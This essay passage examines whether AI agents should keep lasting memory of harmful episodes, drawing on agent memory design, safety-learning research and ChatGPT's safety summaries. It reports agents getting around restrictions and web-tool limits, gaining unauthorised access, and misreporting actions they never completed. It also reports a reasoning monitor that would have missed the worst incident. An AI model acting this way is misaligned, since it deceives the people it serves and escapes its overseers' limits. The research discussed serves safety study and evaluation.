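# Should AI agents keep permanent memory of past harmful episodes?

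## What an agent's memory of a harmful episode is

An AI agent is a computer program, built around a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions. The user usually sets the goal in ordinary language, and developers give the model tools for reaching it, such as memory, a computer interface and web browsers (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Agents answer customers, write software and buy things online, often with little supervision. Some of their actions go wrong, and some of the people they deal with intend harm. An agent whose memory outlasts the task can keep a record of these failures and encounters.

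A *harmful episode* is an event in which an agent, a user or another party caused harm, nearly did, or showed signs that they were about to. A *harm record* is anything that the agent or its operator (the company or person running it) stores about such an episode and can use later. It may be a one-line note, a full transcript or a mark on someone's account. Such records can stop an accident from happening again. They can also affect how a person is treated for years, or keep influencing an agent's behaviour after they are no longer true. The extent of these effects depends a good deal on how the memory system works.

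### Memory from outside the model

A language model carries nothing over from one session to the next. Training fixes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and ordinary use doesn't change them. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless". Even within a single chat, the surrounding application provides continuity by resending the earlier messages with each new one. The programmer has to keep track of anything that should last longer, as the University of Cambridge teaches students in *Keeping track of information*.

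An agent's whole history may not fit in a single request, because a model accepts only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) gives three more reasons not to send the whole history every time: reprocessing it at each step would be very inefficient, an agent may eventually run for decades, and models of the time did worse with very long inputs.

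So developers store memory outside the model. The application saves some text and later copies part of it into the model's input. In the simplest version, every request includes a short profile or list of notes. If the collection is larger, the application searches it by keyword or by *embedding*, a numerical representation that lets a program match passages by similarity. Other systems write summaries. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a scheduled process named dreaming. The company's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as reviewing past sessions and stored memories, extracting patterns and curating the memories for later use.

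Memory can also be stored in plain files. *Memory tool*, Anthropic's documentation for one such system, gives an example in which a user asks for help with a customer-service ticket. The model requests a listing of its memory directory, and the application returns the names of two files, one of guidelines and one of refund policies. The model reads in the guidelines that it should address customers by their first name, and offers to draft a reply that does so. The system automatically adds an instruction for the model to check this directory before doing anything else.

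None of this alters the model itself. Saving a record is also separate from using it, as AI Engineer's *Agent Memory*, a guide for people who build agents, points out. For example, OpenAI by default stores the responses it returns to developers for 30 days, but a later request uses them only if the developer links to them or sends them again.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, distinguishes agents that reset after each task from agents whose behaviour depends on what they have accumulated. An agent that resets can repeat last week's accident exactly, and it treats a customer who was abusive last week like any other customer.

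### One record, from writing to deletion

An assistant of ordinary design works at a hypothetical small insurance broker's office, where it reads the shared mailbox, drafts replies and sends out documents. In March it emailed the medical report of a client, Hannah Reid, to another client, Hannah Reeve, because it accepted a wrong address suggested by the mail program. In June Paul Dorn, a customer whose claim the insurer had refused, wrote to the assistant that he would come to the office and make somebody pay, but he has not come.

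Researchers divide the life of a memory into different stages. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a loop of writing, managing and reading. *Learning to Remember* (2026) lists five operations, ending with governance, and Ding and colleagues list ten stages. Five steps are enough to describe a harm record: writing, keeping, retrieval, action and deletion.

At the *writing* step, a model, a person or a background process selects an event to record and describes it in words. The assistant might save this: "Sent Hannah Reid's medical report to Hannah Reeve. Accepted a suggested address without checking it." The note usefully records the cause of the error, but it also names two people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude usually refuses to write sensitive information into memory files, and advises developers who want a stronger guarantee to remove it before saving.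 A filter could easily miss this note because it contains no diagnosis, though it still reveals that Reid has a medical report.

During *keeping*, other processes index the record for search, merge it with similar notes, or condense a month of notes into a paragraph. Anything they make from the original is *derived memory*. By autumn the office may hold the March note, a line in a summary about "problems with medical documents", and a general rule about addresses. Ding and colleagues warn that summaries tend to lose their sources, and then nobody can trace the summary line back to the email behind it.

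*Retrieval* is the step at which the system selects stored memories and gives them to the model. When the assistant next sends a medical report, a search for "medical report" should bring up the March note. A search for "Hannah Reid" will also bring it up, even when she has only asked about her premium. AI Engineer separates two decisions here: which records the agent may use at all for this person and task, and which of those are most useful. A record about the wrong person should be excluded however closely its wording matches the search, and such a mix-up is a realistic risk in an office with both a Reid and a Reeve.

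The next step is *action*. With the March note in its input, the assistant may ask a colleague to confirm the address. With the June note in its input, it may answer Dorn curtly, pass his message to a manager, or decline to deal with him. Apart from leaks, this is the only step at which a harm record affects anyone. Ding and colleagues stress that stored state can authorise an action as well as inform it. The note "send Dorn's messages to the manager" works as a standing order, possibly long after the person who approved it has left.

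*Deletion* means removing a record and everything derived from it, so that it no longer affects behaviour. An ordinary delete button does not do this. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate memory saved from it. To remove the information, a user has to delete the memory, the original chat and any other source that contains it, and OpenAI may still keep logs of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

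Researchers have paid much less attention to forgetting than to writing or retrieving memories. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 touch on retrieval, 200 on writing and 66 on forgetting. They describe their collection as a scoped map rather than a census, and the small number of works on forgetting does not prove that products delete memories badly.

Memory designs also differ in who can edit or delete memories. DeChant proposes that users should be able to add and delete an agent's memories, but that the agent should not be able to edit them. Anthropic's file tool lets the model rewrite and delete its own files, though a related Anthropic product, described in *Using agent memory*, has a read-only setting. This matters more for records of harm than for most memories, because an agent that can edit its memories could remove the account of its own mistake.

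### Whom the record is about

The party at fault in a harm record can be the agent itself, a user, or a third party, which may be another agent. The March note records the assistant's own mistake. The June note records a threat by a user, since Dorn was writing to the assistant when he made it. An outsider who planted false bank details in an invoice would be a third party, as would the insurer's claims agent if it sent over another company's files. A record usually includes people other than the party at fault. The March note names Reid, the victim, and Reeve, a bystander, even though it is supposed to be about software.

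It also matters who supplied the account. AI Engineer gives the example of Mira telling a project assistant that Leon prefers email. Mira is the speaker, Leon the subject and the assistant the recorder. The source matters more when the claim is an accusation. If the receptionist tells the assistant that Dorn also shouted at her on the telephone, a careful assistant records her as the source. If it writes only "Dorn is abusive", her accusation is stored as fact, though Dorn has had no chance to reply. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that several agents can share, with a log of which agent and session each memory came from. The log helps a developer trace a bad entry, but agents that never dealt with Dorn may already have read it.

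A *lesson* is a harm record reduced to a general rule of conduct that names no one. A *person flag* is a harm record that is attached to an identifiable person or account and changes how they are treated. A harm record can take either form, whether it concerns the agent's own mistake or someone else's misconduct.

| Episode | As a lesson | As a person flag |
|---|---|---|
| The misdirected medical report | Before sending a medical document, compare the address with the client file. | Hannah Reeve has seen another client's medical report; check with a manager before sending her anything. |
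| The threat | If a message threatens violence, stop replying and alert the manager. | Paul Dorn threatened staff; pass all his messages to the manager. |

The lesson omits details of the episode, so a new receptionist could not learn from it that the man at the door is the one who wrote in June. The flag can easily go beyond what the episode supports. AI Engineer points out that a request for bullet points in one report does not justify a standing preference for them everywhere, and one furious email is similarly weak evidence for "Dorn is violent". Both forms are already in use. Developers feed agents lessons from past failures to make them safer, and OpenAI makes limited safety use of context about ChatGPT users in rare, high-risk situations, even when those users have turned memory off.

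### What "permanent" means, and the alternatives

No rule ends the use of a permanent record, so it stays in the store and can be retrieved for as long as the system runs. An operator who does not want that has three main options.

- *Expiry* ends the use of a record after a set time or condition, such as a year without another threat.
- *Sealing* keeps the record but closes it to most users and uses. A manager looking into a new threat could open the June note, while the assistant could not open it to draft a letter about Dorn's premium.
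- *Deletion*, as above, removes the record together with its derived memory.

Existing products offer rough versions of each. In Anthropic's memory stores, archiving comes close to sealing: it makes a store read-only, bars new sessions from using it, and cannot be undone. But it applies to a whole store, so an operator can seal a single note this way only if the note has its own store. Deleting a single memory leaves its earlier versions in place, normally for 30 days after they were written. To remove the text sooner, a developer has to redact those versions, which erases the content but keeps the record of who changed what and when. Archiving works differently in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, archiving a chat does not change how long the company keeps it, and OpenAI lists archived chats among the places a user must clear to remove remembered information.

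Anthropic advises developers who use its file tool to periodically delete memory files that haven't been read for a long time. This rule tends to delete the wrong harm records, because a note about a rare and serious accident may go unread for a year and then matter a great deal. AI Engineer suggests tracking separately how long a record is useful and how long the operator has permission to keep it, since either period can end first. Some systems instead let memories fade by giving older records less weight in a search. Ding and colleagues observe that this doesn't delete the records, because the right query will still find them.

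Expiry and sealing both rely on an agent being able to store something without using it. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a system that keeps every observation in an archive and selects which facts reach the model for each question. After a person changes jobs, for example, the system should leave out her old employer when asked where she works now, but it still needs that fact to answer where she worked before. On 78 questions about facts that had changed, one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 93.59% with the full system and 60.26% when the replaced facts stayed active. The test measured correct answers, not harm or fairness, but it shows that a system can keep an old fact out of an answer without deleting it.

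This makes sealing harm records practical, but people can no longer infer from an agent's silence that a record is gone. ChatGPT has an option labelled "Don't mention this again", which reduces later references to a piece of information but leaves the source in place. If the assistant never brings up the threat again, Dorn cannot tell whether the office deleted the note or merely stopped using it. An unused note can still leak, or come back into use when somebody changes the settings.

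### The choice in front of the office

If the broker keeps both notes permanently, as written, the March note will prompt the assistant to check addresses next year and in ten years, whoever is then on the staff. It will also keep Reid's name next to the words "medical report" where every later session can read them, even though the original harm was the exposure of her medical details. Reducing the note to a lesson would fix that, but the office would lose its own account of what happened, which Reid might one day want.

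The assistant will see the June note whenever Dorn writes, whether about a claim or a change of address. This protects people if he is dangerous, including colleagues who join after everyone else has forgotten him. But if he was only angry for one afternoon, the assistant will still be guarded with him for as long as he remains a customer, because the note will stay the same even if he changes. He probably won't know why.

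The broker has to choose a rule on the day the assistant writes each note, before anyone knows whether Dorn meant his threat. The rule has to cover which harm records an agent should keep, in what form, for which uses, and for how long. The right choice depends partly on factual questions: whether remembered mistakes prevent new ones, how quickly an old threat stops predicting another, and whether an agent can delete a record once it has learned from it. It also depends on what the office owes to Reid, to Dorn, and to the receptionist who will be at the front desk if Dorn does come.

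## How remembered failures prevent new ones

The case for keeping harm records is that an agent without them can repeat its failures. If the assistant at the broker's office repeated a mistake, another client would suffer from it.

Better testing before release would not remove the problem, because many of the rules an agent needs are local. Whether the assistant may send a policy document to a client's husband depends on whose names are on the policy and what the office has promised its clients. No developer can write all of these rules down in advance. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about guardrails, the programs that check an agent's proposed actions and allow or refuse them. A guardrail with one fixed idea of harm will be too lax in some offices and too strict in others. Users report only a few of its mistakes, and retraining it after each batch of reports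 is often impractical. But the operator can store the reports and give the guardrail the lessons from them when it checks later actions.

### From a report to a rule

LiSA (Lifelong Safety Adaptation), from researchers at Google and Seoul National University, adds a memory of reported mistakes to a guardrail model without changing the model itself. The guardrail answers "allow" or "refuse" to each request. When a user reports a wrong answer, the system saves the case with the corrected answer.

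When the day ends, a larger model reads the new reports and writes up to three general rules, each with a recommended answer. Its instructions are to keep the rules reusable and to avoid names and wording from particular cases. One rule from the experiments allows people in confidential jobs to share general or public information, such as event schedules, as long as they disclose nothing protected. The system then merges rules that are very similar.

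General rules fail when similar cases have opposite right answers. Coworkers can usually share routine information, but they should not pass a client's insurance details to someone with no need to know them. Suppose a rule covers 10% of all requests, and the right answer to 30% of those is "refuse". Always applying "allow" would then give the wrong answer to 3% of all requests. In general, a finer distinction can correct at most the share of requests the rule covers, multiplied by the share of those whose right answer is the less common one.

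LiSA therefore looks for clusters of similar cases that were corrected in opposite directions, and writes *local rules* listing the details that separate the two groups. In one example, telling others that a friend had attended a public lecture was appropriate when the event was an interfaith dialogue, and inappropriate when it involved a fringe group with radical beliefs.

When a new request arrives, the system retrieves at most two general rules, two local rules and five similar past cases. The guardrail model must decide whether each one applies before it answers. If the search finds no usable rule, the guardrail answers as it would have without a memory.

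### How much evidence a rule needs

A report can be wrong, so LiSA holds a general rule back until it has enough support. The system counts the corrections that agree with the rule (supports, *s*) and those that disagree (contradictions, *c*). The success rate, *s*/(*s* + *c*), is an inadequate measure of reliability because a rule that has never been wrong scores 100% whether it has been right once or fifty times.

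LiSA treats the rule's true reliability as an unknown number between 0 and 1. It starts by assuming every value is equally likely, then updates with each support or contradiction. After *s* supports and *c* contradictions, the result is the probability distribution Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*), which narrows as evidence accumulates. LiSA uses a low quantile of this distribution as the rule's confidence score. At the 10% quantile, for instance, there is a 90% probability that the rule's true reliability is higher than the score.

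For a rule with *s* supports and no contradictions, the score at the 10% quantile is the (*s* + 1)th root of 0.1. This is about 0.32 with one support and about 0.81 with ten. Adding one contradiction to the ten supports lowers the score to about 0.71.

In their experiments, Kim and colleagues used the stricter 5% quantile and required a score of at least 0.55. A rule with four supports and no contradictions falls just short, at 0.549, and a rule with five passes, at 0.607. A rule with one contradiction needs about seven supports, and a rule with five contradictions needs about fifteen. The score is deliberately pessimistic, so a threshold of 0.55 is more demanding than it sounds. On average, the distribution puts the reliability of a rule with five supports and no contradictions at about 0.86.

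The gate is looser in practice than the formula suggests. A new rule gets its first supports from every report that day with the same corrected answer, even if some of those reports were about something else, so it could pass on its first evening. Local rules do not go through the gate. LiSA shows them to the model with their counts, as a warning that similar cases have gone both ways, and leaves the model to weigh them.

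### What the memory was worth

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three benchmarks. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ contain decisions about sharing private information, and AgentHarm contains harmful tasks that a user might give an agent. The researchers simulated 50 requests a day for ten days on the privacy benchmarks, and 60 a day for five days on AgentHarm. After each day, every system received feedback on which of its answers were wrong, updated its memory, and was tested on the same held-out cases, 500 for each privacy benchmark and 116 for AgentHarm. Variants of one scenario never appeared in both the feedback and the test.

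The researchers ran every experiment five times with different random seeds. They scored the answers by macro-F1, which weights "allow" and "refuse" equally, so a guardrail can't do well by refusing everything. A perfect score is 1. To test the effect of false reports, they also reversed a random 10% or 20% of the corrected answers. The table gives final-day averages over the three benchmarks, with Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite model as the guardrail.

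| What the guardrail remembers | All reports correct | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| A checklist built from failures (AGrail) | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Stored cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| General rules (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| General and local rules, with a gate (LiSA) | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

The guardrail did better with every kind of memory than with none, even when one report in five was wrong. With accurate reports, LiSA closed about four fifths of the gap between the guardrail's score without memory and a perfect score. Kim and colleagues had to adapt Synapse and ReasoningBank, which were designed for longer reasoning tasks, so the table is a better guide to kinds of memory than to the original systems.

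General rules work clearly better than stored cases when the reports are accurate, but slightly worse when 20% of the reports are wrong. Rules are useful because they are broad and leave out detail, but for the same reasons a false rule does more damage. Suppose a colleague mistakenly tells the broker's assistant that it should not have sent a policy document to a client's husband, when the couple hold the policy jointly. If the system stores this as a case, the case will mostly come up again for that couple or for very similar requests, alongside other cases that may contradict it. If the system turns it into the rule "do not send policy documents to spouses", the mistake will affect every joint policyholder. The rule also leaves out the details that might have let a later reader notice the mistake.

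LiSA's two additions, local rules and a gate, help in different conditions. When reports were accurate, removing the local rules lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931, while removing the gate lowered it only to 0.959. When 20% of reports were wrong, LiSA without its gate scored 0.854, no better than ReasoningBank. A gate based on the plain success rate raised the score to 0.883, and LiSA's own gate, which uses the Beta score, raised it to 0.917.

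How well the rules are written also matters. When the small guardrail model wrote them instead of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, the score with accurate reports fell to 0.915, about the same drop as when a fifth of the reports are wrong. An office that has a small model write its rules may lose much of the benefit, and a poor rule stays in use long after it is written.

The results may be weaker in a real office. Kim and colleagues point out that they used simulations rather than logs from a working guardrail, and that real reports may be late, correlated or systematically wrong. Correlation and systematic error would weaken the gate in particular. If each report has an independent 20% chance of being false, five in a row should all be false about once in 3,000 tries. But if five colleagues share a misunderstanding of the privacy policy, or a dislike of one customer, their reports still count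 as five supports.

The simulation also provided more feedback than agents may get in practice, because each system learned about every mistake it had made that day. In the broker's office, Hannah Reeve might have deleted the misdirected report without telling anyone. Ten days is also too short to show the effects of years of accumulated memory, and in some other experiments, agents with longer memories commit more violations.

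### Lessons for agents that act

A guardrail only says yes or no. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCoEvo*, built a memory for agents that carry out whole tasks with tools, where a lesson can also change how the agent does the work. After each task, a second model reads the transcript and the official result, and decides whether to store anything. It can store five kinds of knowledge:

- general safety instructions
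- short lessons backed by feedback
- step-by-step procedures
- experience about what the agent may do without further permission
- rules for acting on the verdicts of a guard, a separate model that judges whether an action is safe

The instructions for this second model prohibit lessons that contain private data, passwords, task identifiers or the exact text of an attack. They require at least three separate episodes as the basis for a new procedure. They also prohibit lessons that would teach the agent to get around a safety check. Without this last rule, an agent that a guard has blocked could easily "learn" that another tool gets the job done.

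Cheng and colleagues give an example in which a user reports power cuts in the northern sector of a city. The agent finds three numbered sectors, notes that it is unclear which is the northern one, and sends a repair team to Sector 1 anyway. It then checks the system, which shows no repair team on the way, but tells the user that it has dispatched one. The second model drew two lessons from this, without mentioning the city, the sector or the user. An agent should not change critical infrastructure when it knows that the target is ambiguous, and it should report what its checks actually show.

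The researchers ran the agent, based on the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model, through 1,024 tasks in a fixed order, so that it could learn only from tasks it had already finished. Without protection, 74.71% of the tasks ended unsafely. The rate fell to 28.42% with SafeCoEvo's initial instructions frozen, and to 17.97% when SafeCoEvo could write lessons. Retraining the guard partway through, on the episodes collected so far, lowered the rate to 14.01%. The best competing system, SHE, which also updates its safety instructions from experience, reached 24.06%.

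The drop from 28.42% to 17.97% is the most useful result here because the lessons were the only thing that changed. The lessons also raised the agent's task completion rate from 43.75% to 75.20%. Much of that gain came from tasks in which an attacker tries to interfere with the agent. With the frozen instructions, the agent usually avoided harm in those tasks but failed to do what the user had asked. An agent that doesn't learn from its failures can therefore also remain too cautious to be useful.

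On 300 fresh tasks, with no further learning, the full system had 7.67% unsafe outcomes, compared with 29.19% for SHE. In the 200 tasks with an attacker, learning reduced unsafe outcomes from 20% to zero. But in the 100 tasks that tested ordinary safety, the system that had learned had 23% unsafe outcomes, compared with 17% for the frozen version. That difference of six tasks could be due to chance, and a version whose guard had trained on all 1,024 episodes also had 17%. Still, there is no sign that learning helped on new tasks of this kind. One possible reason is that attackers reuse their methods while accidents vary more. If so, the broker can expect more benefit from lessons about forged invoices than from lessons about the assistant's own mistakes, although LiSA's results on privacy decisions are more encouraging.

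### When investigators need the episode itself

Lessons serve the agent's next decision. People who have to find out what happened, tell those affected and repair the damage need much more. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
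- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a web tool

The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them.

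The only lesson an agent needs from this episode is not to submit forms on real websites during a test. Anthropic drew a similar lesson and has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. If Anthropic had kept only the lesson, it might have prevented the next false tip, but it could not have corrected this one. The police needed to know which site had received the tip so that they could find it and check whether a detective had acted on it.

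The original record also matters because the first explanation of a failure may be wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up connected them. The company found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and described them as closer to operational failures. Claude had apparently believed that everything it touched was part of a simulation. The obvious lesson was to isolate the test machines properly.

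By September Anthropic had changed its diagnosis. Its researchers reread the transcripts, restarted models from points within them, and altered the evidence to see whether the behaviour changed. They concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task. The company admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Isolating the machines was still right, but it was only part of the remedy. The researchers could correct the diagnosis because they had kept the transcripts. A lesson contains somebody's explanation of an event, and nobody can recheck that explanation if the operator keeps the lesson but deletes the record of the event.

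The agent may be the worst choice to write that explanation. The company tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. A model writing a lesson from the same transcript might well have made the same mistake.

Keeping transcripts also let the company find an incident it had missed. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the first search had left out. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An operator that deleted all transcripts after 30 days could not have found the January case in August. This is a strong argument for keeping episodes for at least several months, apart from any legal duty to keep logs. The argument is weaker for the broker, whose transcripts are full of clients'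 medical and financial details, than for Anthropic, which was searching records of tests, training and internal work.

### How much of the benefit needs a name

Recording a person's name seems to add very little to an agent's ability to avoid repeating its own mistakes. Cheng and colleagues banned private data from their lessons, and the lessons still cut unsafe outcomes by more than a third. LiSA tested its guardrail on different scenarios from the ones it had learned from, so the gains could not have come from recognising a particular person. General rules alone did better than stored cases as long as the reports were accurate.

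LiSA's local rules can still contain people's names. The ban on names applies when a model writes general rules, but a fixed template produces the local rules, and no step removes names from them. The published example about the public lecture mentions Ben, Emily and Sarah. This matters because the local rules account for most of LiSA's advantage over general rules when reports are accurate. The useful part of that example is the contrast between an interfaith dialogue and a fringe group, and "a friend" would work as well as "Ben". Neither research team compared the same lessons with and without names, so it is unknown exactly how much removing them would weaken the lessons. A large effect seems unlikely when the lesson is about what kind of information the agent may share, and why.

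Removing names may not be enough to protect people in a small office. Everybody at the broker's would know who is meant by "Check the address before sending a psychiatric report for the client who owns the bakery." The lesson should leave out the bakery and probably the type of report. Sometimes a name is useful without the episode. A warning that two clients, Reid and Reeve, are easy to confuse would help the assistant without mentioning a misdirected medical report.

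The needs of the agent and the investigator are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear. The assistant can keep the lesson in its working memory, while the full account of March, with both clients' names and the wrong address, goes into a sealed file that the assistant cannot search. SafeCoEvo already provides part of what this requires. It stores each lesson with a code that identifies the transcript behind it, so an investigator with access to the transcripts can trace the lesson to its source. If the lesson turns out to be wrong, someone can look up the episode and correct the lesson. If the office later deletes the episode, the assistant will still have the lesson and will continue to check addresses.

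This arrangement works for the March note because the danger came from how the assistant handled addresses, and the same carelessness could have exposed any client. With the June note, the receptionist could not learn who Paul Dorn is from a general lesson about threats. Neither set of experiments tested an agent on people who come back, so their success with lessons that omit names is no evidence that the office can safely delete his.

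## Remembering warning signs about a particular person

In September Paul Dorn writes to the broker's assistant again, asking when the office closes and whether the receptionist works on Fridays. These would be ordinary questions from almost any other customer. The assistant can treat them differently only if it knows that he threatened the staff in June. No general rule contains that fact, so the office needs some kind of person flag.

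Chatbot companies have the same problem with vast numbers of users they never meet. OpenAI has described how ChatGPT carries warning signs about a user between chats. A mass shooting in Canada in February 2026 showed that a chatbot company can have a record of a dangerous person and still fail to prevent harm.

### Notes carried between conversations

Some dangers are visible only across separate chats. A user might write on Monday about wanting to hurt an ex-partner, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask how to find somebody's new address, a request that looks routine by itself.

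OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 14, 2026) introduces *safety summaries*, which are short, factual notes about earlier context that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them when it finds signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier conversation it should draw on, and how long ChatGPT should use it.

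OpenAI says it keeps the summaries for a limited time, uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and does not use them to personalise answers. When ChatGPT is given a summary, it may try to calm the user, withhold dangerous details or suggest something safer. A mistake at this level usually does little harm. For example, a novelist might get a vaguer answer about a murder plot.

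OpenAI tested how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations. The table gives the improvements it reported.

| Where the warning signs appeared | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| In separate conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model) | 39% | 52% |

These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the rates it started from. If 52% is a relative gain, the old rate of safe responses was at most about 66%, because a higher rate multiplied by 1.52 would exceed 100%. If 52% is a gain in percentage points, the old rate was at most 48%. Either way, ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of these tests. The new failure rate could be close to zero or well over half. The tests were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't apply to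 ordinary chats.

OpenAI also graded the summaries themselves, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality over more than 4,000 evaluations. Factuality matters more to the person described. If the scale starts at 1, a 4.34 average could mean that most summaries contain a small inaccuracy, or that about one in six is completely wrong and the rest are perfect.

In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries do not make ordinary answers worse, but it does not show how many harmless users are given one. OpenAI has not published that number, or how long the "limited time" is. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI promises that people can appeal enforcement decisions, such as bans. But a summary may change the answers a user gets without any such decision, and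 the company has announced no way for users to see, correct or contest one.

### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed two members of her family at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

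O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025 an automated system detected the attacker's account, and human reviewers considered whether to ban it and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. According to MobileSyrup (2026), the company had also argued that over-enforcement could distress young people and invade their privacy. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. O'Leary wrote that under the newer rules the company would refer the June account to the police.

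OpenAI could still identify the banned account in February, so forgetting was not the problem. Its staff had decided in June that the evidence did not justify a referral, and the ban applied only to that account, so she could get around it by using another one. OpenAI has promised to get better at detecting people who do this. But to recognise a banned user under new details, a company must collect and compare identifying information about all its users, which reduces everyone else's privacy. It may also make mistakes, for instance when two people in a family share a computer.

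Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the home several times over her mental health, and had seized guns there and later returned them. A warning from OpenAI might have changed that decision. US prosecutors allege that she discussed preparations with an accomplice from November 2025, five months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that no attack was imminent in June. But a warning sign can be worth knowing about long before there is a plan, and a test of imminence tends to miss such cases. The eight-month gap also counts against very short retention. If OpenAI had erased all trace of the ban after 30 days, it would have had nothing to match a later account against.

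Survivors, victims' families and the province have sued OpenAI. The province alleges that company leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, overruled safety staff who recommended contacting the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), this allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. On December 7 OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), it argued that a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person does not apply to it.

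In its defence, OpenAI added that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Some of the refusals may have had nothing to do with violence, but that many form a pattern worth investigating. If a chatbot judges each request separately, it can refuse correctly every time without anyone adding up the refusals.

The courts may decide what OpenAI owed the victims. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, points out that restricting access to chatbots would not settle what companies must do when they detect alarming behaviour. For now, OpenAI largely sets its own threshold for acting on such behaviour.

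### From added caution to a call to the police

OpenAI has loosened that threshold, and a user no longer needs to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack to meet it. After an automated system flags an account or conversation, trained staff read the flagged material with the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or ask for a deeper investigation, in which mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

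On October 30, OpenAI announced some intermediate steps. When recent chats contain warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more careful with information that could be misused (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). It will also be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously hurting someone. If it ends several chats for this reason, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account (Constantin, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, 2026). OpenAI planned to begin introducing these measures within a few weeks, but it has not defined what counts as a warning sign.

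A range of responses is better than a choice between doing nothing and calling the police, since the evidence about most people will be weak. But with a range, even a weak sign has some effect on how ChatGPT treats its user. The word "recent" is important in the first of these measures because it keeps one bad week from affecting someone's answers for years, provided that OpenAI interprets it narrowly.

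OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It has hundreds of millions of users, so that is about one referral per million users, or fewer. Rijo (2026) observes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of the year. The periods differ, but OpenAI seems to contact the police far more often than governments contact it in an emergency.

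OpenAI linked to a news report about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. According to Rijo, he was accused of spending two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. Those dates mean his detention began around June 20, before the quarter in question.

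If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. The man's lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI supplied only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, investigators may not be able to tell whether someone who typed "yes, tonight" was agreeing to a plan or to ring a helpline. A harm record that may send someone to jail should include both the user's messages and the AI's replies.

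OpenAI's safeguards can also miss people who are in danger. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported on a related feature that alerts parents to dangerous chats. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and received no alerts. This result is a reason to want outside measurements of safety summaries and police referrals too, which the assessment did not test.

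### Why most flags are wrong when danger is rare

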